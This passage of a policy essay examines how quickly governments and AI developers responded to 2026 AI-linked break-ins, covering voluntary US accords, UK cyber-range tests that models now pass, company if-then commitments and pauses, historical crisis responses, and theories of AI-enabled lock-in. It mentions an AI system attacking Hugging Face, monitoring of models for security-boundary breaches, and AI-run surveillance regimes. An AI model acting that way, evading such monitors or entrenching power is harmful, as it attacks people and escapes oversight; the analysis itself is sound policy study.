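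Some of this apparent two-month response to the break-ins rests on work that began before anyone had disclosed them. On 5 May, according to the consultancy EY, the administration announced voluntary agreements with several developers for early access to their models. An executive order on 2 June then set up a process for reviewing models before release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that officials went through the resulting testing framework with four companies on 3 and 4 August. The framework lets a company submit a model up to 30 days before release.

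The accord creates no new legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of putting the measures into law later. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility. By Liu's test, the signing was therefore an announcement. Alabama's attorney general came closer to a response five weeks before the signing, by subpoenaing OpenAI in an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The subpoena came about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and relied on powers the state already had.

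The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, 154 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. This is still quick for a voluntary scheme, and much quicker than the EU's high-risk rules, but the two are hard to compare because a company that breaches the AI Act can face a fine, while missing the December deadline means breaking a promise to the president.

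### Tests that AI models outgrow

Governments also need to know what new models can do, and their response time includes the months it takes to build a good test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete a range called The Last Ones. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

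The institute had already begun to consider harder ranges because it would soon be unable to tell the best models apart using one without defences. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, whose network has stronger security controls and no planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and expected it to last for some time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

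Under eight months passed between the two announcements, but we can't calculate a growth rate from that interval because the two networks differ and a pass is little evidence of how much harder a test the model could have passed. The results also don't show that a member of the public could use the model in this way, since the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and the range had no active defenders. But five months is a long time to spend on a test that the first strong model passes. Under the American framework, an evaluator may have a new model for at most 30 days before release. That is long enough to run existing tests but far too short to build one like Zero Energy after seeing what the model can do.

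A test result can reach defenders quickly. A day after one such result, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. They then have to find the money and staff to do so, and nobody has measured how long that takes.

### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

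Some companies have also slowed their own work. OpenAI paused some of its model work in August and delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it does not count as a response to the summer's break-ins.

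The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, including work that will make the next training run more efficient, and partly because its competitors have not stopped. One of them may be the first to build a dangerous system whatever Anthropic does.

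A rough calculation with made-up shares gives a result of the same size. Suppose that the postponed run accounts for a fifth of Anthropic's progress during those weeks, and that Anthropic accounts for a third of progress at the frontier. Then the frontier loses

42 days × 1/5 × 1/3 = 2.8 days.

If every leading company took the same step, the last factor would rise to 1 and the loss to about eight days. The loss would approach the full six weeks only if the companies also stopped their smaller research. The forecasters' model is far more detailed, and both shares here are guesses, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter. The postponement would be longer if Anthropic were well ahead of its competitors, or if large training runs drove most progress.

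None of the legislatures or treaty bodies described above could complete a single step in two or three days, so a delay by one company gives governments almost no useful extra time. The delay's value depends on what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks, which the estimate does not measure, and on whether others follow. Anthropic says it favours a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development.

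### The Manchester Compact and earlier deadlines

The latest attempt at coordination between governments came from Britain on 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's announcement, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, this would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

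The provision on incidents would be useful, since Hugging Face spent days over the summer not knowing whose system had attacked it. But the compact is still a proposal, and if governments adopt it in 2027, that will be about five to seventeen months after Hugging Face's disclosure. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so countries would still have to pass their own laws. Burnham has indicated that a dedicated British AI bill should wait until after the international principles. An earlier British government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later no such law exists.

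Most earlier target dates for international agreements have proved too optimistic. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In 2026 governments decided to start drafting one. In September 2025 a group of scientists, former officials and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed, with robust enforcement. In early December 2026 the British government was still asking other countries to accept the basic principle of human control. Both dates were demands rather than forecasts, and campaigners have good reason to set deadlines earlier than they expect anyone to meet. The European Commission's timetable for the AI Act was closer to a forecast, and it was off by two years, even though the law's drafters already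 had a parliament, a legal basis and a set procedure.

### Slow procedure and deliberate refusal

Some of these intervals reflect a government's choice not to act when it could have, rather than how quickly it was able to act. In those cases, a faster procedure would not have led to action.

American federal policy is the clearest example. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration also moved quickly in 2026, producing an executive order, a testing framework and an accord within four months. All three were voluntary for the companies because Trump wanted them to be. EY reports that the administration had shelved an earlier draft of the June order after White House officials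 and industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation. This disagreement over substance delayed the order by weeks, but working through such disagreements is part of a government's job.

California went without a safety law for the largest AI models in 2025 because its governor vetoed a bill, not because its legislature was slow. In 2024 the legislature passed the bill in under seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models according to their size rather than how risky their use was. Exactly a year later, he signed the narrower law that now applies.

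Europe's delays in regulating AI come from both slow procedure and deliberate choice. Legislators wanted the AI Act but took three years to agree on it, and the standards bodies were then late in producing the standards. The proposal to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems followed partly from that delay and partly from a wish to lighten the burden on European companies.

The autonomous weapons talks are the hardest to classify, because their procedure can make a refusal look like slowness. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can hold back the rest. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, voted 166 to three for a resolution calling for further talks on such weapons, with Russia among the three. In Geneva, Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. More meetings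 or better-prepared diplomats could have shortened those thirteen years only slightly. A majority could have moved faster by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but some of the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably have stayed out.

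## What makes institutions respond faster, and what are the costs?

A government willing to act can save time by doing part of the work before the danger appears. Different kinds of preparation shorten different stages of a response, so the best choice depends on where an institution loses time.

| Means | Stages it mainly shortens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money and legal authority already in place | Decision, implementation | The US central bank's emergency lending in 2008 |
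| Triggers agreed in advance | Decision | AI companies' safety frameworks |
| Automatic rules | Decision, implementation | Stock-market circuit breakers |
| Rehearsals | Reporting, decision | Simulated cyberattacks |
| Technical staff | Detection, decision | Government AI testing centres |
| AI tools for officials | Detection, reporting | Software that sorts possible threats for FBI field offices |

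### Money and authority in the 2008 banking crisis

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, a failing insurer, under an emergency power dating from the 1930s. The Treasury wanted to buy the bad assets that threatened other banks, but it needed money from Congress, and on 20 September it sent a three-page request for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell almost 9 per cent that day. Congress then passed an amended version, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 October.

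The loan made under the existing power took one day, while the new law took 18, which is extremely fast for legislation. Congress used some of that time to improve the bill. The Treasury's request would have barred courts and agencies from reviewing its decisions, but by the first vote negotiators had added a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. The bill's rejection in that vote added four days and led mainly to a higher limit on insured bank deposits and a package of tax breaks.

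The law gave the Treasury wide discretion, and by mid-October the Treasury was planning to buy shares in banks instead of their bad assets. But the use of broad powers can lead lawmakers to restrict them. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single company, so the Fed could not make the AIG loan today.

### Circuit breakers and other triggers

A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that sets off a specified response. It shortens the decision stage because people have already argued about what to do. If nobody has to approve the response when the condition is met, the trigger is an automatic rule.

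Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, are the best-known example. American exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent fall that would have halted the whole market. But a separate rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a heavily traded futures contract for five seconds. According to the US regulators' joint report, buyers returned during the pause and the price began to recover. Individual shares had no comparable protection, and some traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

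Within weeks regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with limits on how far a price can move in a few minutes. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

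A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. These were so close together that traders seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. The exchanges shut early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, had conditions that were too strict. It would pay poor countries only if at least twelve weeks had passed since an outbreak began and enough people had died in more than one country. In twelve weeks, an outbreak that doubles every four days would grow about two-million-fold. The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020, which killed more than 2,000 people, nearly all of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the conditions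 were met in spring 2020.

### If-then commitments by AI companies

An if-then commitment applies the same idea to AI. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) points out that people who disagree about whether such abilities are imminent can still agree on what to do if they appear.

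Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Under it, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stronger filters and better protection against theft of the model. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

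The less demanding commitments worked. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and that the commitment had pushed it to build better filters. But the company could not always tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. When the company was unsure, it introduced the safeguards anyway.

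On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. It also expected to need help with the strongest safeguards from governments, which had been slow to act. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

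Critics took the change as proof that such pledges have little value. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were also negative at first but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. Still, a report that the risk is unacceptable, issued while the company carries on, is a much less credible signal of danger than a pause would have been.

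OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is more encouraging. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its framework. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). If the trigger had required certainty, the stricter rules would have started more than three weeks later.

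OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Astra results and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the framework was not the only cause. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra met it and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

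OpenAI also adopted a stricter rule for alerts. Fortune (2026) reports that the company learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened. Its new monitoring system is designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

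Companies can also slow down without a trigger. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it judged that appropriate. Its training delay that November was one such choice, as shown by the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But nobody outside the company could have counted on that delay or planned around it.

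Circuit breakers work better than if-then commitments partly because everyone can see a share price, and because a halt stops all traders at once for a short, known period. An AI company has to infer a model's abilities from imperfect tests, and a pause may let its competitors overtake it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies still largely choose their own thresholds. Triggers would be more reliable if one outside body measured the capability and the resulting duty applied to every developer. They would still need a rule for doubtful results, such as the one OpenAI followed in August.

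### Exercises, staff and AI tools

Rehearsals can reveal gaps in a plan, but someone then has to fix them. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic that produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, months into a real pandemic, the government had fully carried out only eight.

Exercises for AI emergencies are newer. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two with AI companies, simulating security incidents that involved AI systems. It used the results to write a guide to sharing information voluntarily during an incident. RAND, a policy research organisation, ran games in which participants played senior American officials facing deadly cyberattacks by AI agents of unknown origin. The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible, and they needed quick technical analysis to find out. Hugging Face faced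 the same problem in July 2026.

AI companies have also been working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Such planning could speed up their response, although a company worried about public anger may prepare to protect itself as well as the public.

Governments need their own technical staff to judge what companies tell them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that just under 3 per cent of the more than 56,000 US federal job advertisements for technical staff since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Security clearances slow hiring further. Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that many leading AI researchers were born abroad and that the government has no quick way to vet them for secret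 work. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney estimates that a fully capable federal AI testing centre would cost about $84 million a year, and says the government lacks one largely because of inertia and low political priority.

AI could help officials read reports and spot patterns sooner. Brookings found that 41 US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number in 2023. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60 per cent of uses had not moved past trials. Among uses already in operation that could seriously affect people, more than 85 per cent lacked some of the required information about risk management.

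The federal budget process makes it hard for agencies to adopt AI faster because it begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. An agency spending money at the end of that year relies on a forecast made two and a half years earlier. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, as it recently has, it will double ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold. Flexible funds can shorten the wait. But agencies that put off adopting AI until an emergency may buy tools in a hurry and test them poorly, so gradual adoption is probably safer.

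### Do crises open the way to action?

Even a well-prepared government may lack the political support to act. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called these moments policy windows. They close quickly, so those with a proposal ready have a large advantage.

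Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to global AI rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that competition between the United States and China makes binding agreement nearly impossible for now, and that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

One paper compares three crises, including the financial crisis and COVID-19. The financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks, partly because all the major economies suffered and central banks and finance ministries already had authority to act. COVID-19 did far more damage but produced few lasting international arrangements. Governments disputed its origin, experts became politically controversial, and the WHO lacked enforcement powers.

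The WannaCry attack of May 2017 falls between those two cases. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

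They conclude from these cases that governments should draft agreements before a crisis and decide in advance what would trigger emergency powers. Their example is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of climate-warming gases. A draft led by the United States had been ready for years, so countries could agree quickly once the politics changed.

Three cases can suggest which conditions help, but they are too few to show how often a crisis produces good rules. The AI break-ins of 2026 seem most like WannaCry, in that the national response was quick but internationally there were only proposals.

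The main objection to relying on a crisis is that the policy window, when politicians are willing to act, may open after it is too late to prevent the harm. Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not want a crisis, and they warn that waiting for one without preparing may lead to badly designed rules.

A warning can also push governments in the wrong direction. Watney points out that within a year of the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States had created NASA and a new military research agency. The shock sped up the technological race, and an alarming advance by a Chinese AI company could have the same effect. Plans made in advance can also go out of date. A few years ago, Watney writes, AI safety researchers favoured including their own work in models' training data, but many now worry that it teaches models to evade safeguards. A draft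 treaty on AI would therefore need regular revision to be useful in a crisis.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

Acting early sometimes means acting on a false alarm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus related to one found in pigs, and tests showed that it had spread among recruits. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

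Vaccinations began on 1 October, but no epidemic spread beyond Fort Dix. The government stopped the vaccinations in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all, and about 30 people died after developing the syndrome.

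That outcome does not by itself show that the original decision was wrong. If a precaution does harm C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm B if it is, then it is worth taking when the probability of the danger, p, satisfies

p × B > C, or p > C ÷ B.

Suppose that vaccination would have saved 50,000 lives in a pandemic like that of 1957, which killed about 116,000 Americans. Counting only deaths, the programme would have been justified at any probability of such a pandemic above 0.06 per cent (30 deaths ÷ 50,000 lives saved). In later interviews, experts recalled private estimates of about 2 to 20 per cent.

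The stronger criticism is that officials did not reconsider. By October, nearly eight months had passed without an outbreak elsewhere, so the probability of a pandemic had fallen. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review the government commissioned from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, criticised officials for deciding more at once than they had to. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. Some feared that influenza would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, so stockpiling carried a risk too, but setting a date to review the evidence would have had little downside.

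### Emergency powers and lost scrutiny

A state of emergency speeds up decisions by letting a government bypass parliament or suspend some rights. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Part of that association may arise because governments declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble.

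Emergency powers may not save lives. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers*, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared natural disasters of similar severity and found more deaths where constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. This surprised them, and they suggest that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The comparison cannot prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it does not support the idea that a stronger executive handles disasters better.

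Requiring regular approval has been a weak safeguard. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, keeping it in force for almost two years. It then put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. In the United States, a 1976 law requires Congress to consider every six months whether each national emergency should end, but for decades Congress almost never did so. More than 40 emergencies are still in force, the oldest from 1979. Most support sanctions against foreigners, so they affect daily life in the country less than one might expect from their number. Expiry clauses are similarly weak if legislators renew the powers out of habit.

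Independent investigators have done better at catching misuse of money. The special inspector general created by the 2008 rescue law helped secure more than 300 criminal convictions. Congress also released the $700 billion in stages and could have blocked the second half, but chose not to. These checks added little delay because the Treasury could start spending while they operated.

To buy protective equipment quickly in 2020, the British government relaxed its initial checks, awarding contracts without competition and giving priority to suppliers recommended by politicians and officials. About one in ten of these suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. The health department later wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on the equipment in a year. More than half of the write-off was due to prices falling after the rush to buy. In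 January 2022, long after the government had signed the contracts, the High Court ruled that giving these suppliers priority had been unlawful.

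## What is lock-in, and how could a social order become permanent?

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency that justified them, but a later government can still repeal them. Some writers argue that advanced AI could make a social order far harder to undo, so that whoever shapes it this century might shape it for millions of years. They start from the familiar observation that early choices are hard to reverse, then make the much stronger claim that some of them could become permanent.

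### How early choices persist in technology

Path dependence means that early events, which could have gone otherwise, affect which later outcomes are likely. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In the years after 1867, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its type bars jamming, and ended up with a layout close to today's QWERTY. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs that did not jam were already appearing. But the first touch-typing methods, developed late in that decade, used QWERTY. Typists then learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905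 the main rivals began offering QWERTY too.

Economists call this pattern increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. A simple model shows how much early chance can matter. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first three draws are red, the urn holds four red balls out of five, and the expected final share of red is 80 per cent. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The share always settles at some value, but nobody can predict that value before the first draw.

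Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that chance events can leave an economy with a technology that is not the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* reproduces one of Arthur's examples. The first user of technique A gets a payoff of 10, and the first user of technique B gets 4. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten users and B's by 3, so B's would be higher if each had more than 30 users. But each newcomer compares only the current payoffs and picks A, so no one adopts B.

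The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company owning B could sell it below cost until it caught on and recover the loss later. They also disputed David's claim that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much faster, citing studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which technique will prove better, so an inferior one can win before anyone knows. The two sides disagree about how often the wrong technology wins, but neither thinks a keyboard layout is impossible to change. The layout lasts because most people would gain too little from changing it to justify the expense and effort.

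### Why political arrangements are harder to change

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political arrangements are even more prone to lock-in than economic ones. People in power can rewrite the rules to gain more power. Legislators also make their laws hard to repeal because their opponents may soon hold office. Politicians who change course suffer the drawbacks immediately, while the benefits often go to their successors. A badly run ministry, unlike a badly run company, rarely has a competitor that can take its customers.

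Even so, political arrangements do change. Pierson cites a study of American voluntary associations that had each enrolled around 1 per cent of the population at some time. Of the 40 founded before 1900, an impressive ten still enrolled that share about a century later, but the other 30 did not. Pierson rejects the idea that path dependence can freeze a society permanently, arguing that change continues within limits until something disrupts the process that sustains an arrangement. To make a social order permanent, someone would have to protect that process from every serious disruption.

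### Definitions of lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define a feature of society as locked in at a particular time if a very well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and would give far fewer outcomes a real chance afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is what they call global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

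Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If a government creates AI officials that never want to amend its constitution, the officials might be able to amend it but never will. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it treats a ruler's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

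MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, calls this the best definition he knows but prefers to avoid the word "lock-in". It suggests a trap that nobody can leave, whereas he mainly worries about powerful people who could change society and choose not to. There is also no clear line between lock-in and strong path-dependence, because nobody can say exactly how large a fall in uncertainty has to be to count as lock-in. He uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. For instance, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but the long-run future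 could still be better or worse depending on which country it was.

### An institution run by AI

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal exactly, pursue it competently and prevent outsiders from disrupting it.

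Preserving the goal is the easiest part. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask its dead authors about a case they never imagined. An AI that had discussed a great many such cases with the founders could answer for them, and engineers could store its software almost without error. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption. A majority vote among three copies then fails with probability

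3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies it fails about once in 100,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to keep copies in many parts of the world.

Pursuing the goal requires AI systems that share it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution without serious rivals would face an easier version of this problem, because it could use AI of roughly human ability and accept slow, expensive safety checks. A harder problem is that AI systems must learn in order to do their work, which might alter their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to a tested state and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. An institution desperate to avoid change could stop all research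 in philosophy and technology.

In MacAskill's example, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The power then lets the AGI run the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working systems learn and change, reloads an original copy to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

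Preventing disruption would mean controlling people as well as machines. Ordinary regimes depend on soldiers and officials who may desert, but a regime with loyal AI would not need them. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that it could assign an AI of human ability to watch each person. At the 2022 prices they quote, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for each person watched, several times the world's average income. They expect the price to fall and AI to make society much richer, and they suspect that far less surveillance would be enough.

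Natural disasters would be a smaller threat, though not a negligible one over such long periods. Ord has estimated the risk that a natural disaster ends human civilisation for good at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years would be only

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation would do much better, because it could store energy for years without sunlight and would not need crops.

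### Immortality, designed successors and concentrated power

Rulers might also entrench their values by living much longer or by making copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind, or training a close AI imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. It is unclear how much difference longer lives alone would make. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

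Mortal rulers could still pass on their values if they could design their successors. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. Moral views could also stop improving in free societies if each generation designed the next to agree with it, since they may improve partly because young people reject their parents' beliefs.

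People might also make their own beliefs permanent, first by editing digital minds and perhaps later by altering brains. A religious zealot could become unable to doubt, and social pressure might lead others to do the same. Some of these changes would remove any wish to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire.

Competition between states has also driven change, and a global concentration of power would end that competition. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage for one country or alliance. A world dictator could still decide to give up power, but would face little pressure to listen to opposing views. An order could also last without a single ruler if defence became permanently easier than attack, since each state could then keep what it already held. MacAskill thinks widespread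 space settlement might give defenders a lasting advantage, unlike the temporary one they got from castles and trenches.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If the leaders of a world government could secure their position for 10 years, they could use that time to secure it for another 20, and those 20 years to secure it for 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

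Whether it works depends on how quickly the regime becomes safer. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and carries a 10 per cent risk of collapse, the chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Such a regime is certain to fall eventually. But if the risk also halves at each stage, the chance of never falling is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81 per cent.

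In this second case, a regime that survives its first ten years has a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever, even if nobody has yet invented the technology that would make it permanent. Permanence can therefore become likely long before it looks possible, which is one reason to agree on norms early.

MacAskill thinks people could probably begin such a process today, and suggests that the American founders may have done so by accident. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States is first to build superintelligence and sets up AI-enforced institutions based on them. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group could secure its position first and then take centuries to decide which values to preserve, in which case no single moment would look like lock-in.

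### Why past orders fell

No social order has yet proved permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. MacAskill cites the crusade as evidence that people in power try to entrench their beliefs. But even this successful purge did not secure the Catholic Church's position permanently, since it lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism in the sixteenth century.

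Finnveden and colleagues reply that past orders fell for reasons that may not apply in future.

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
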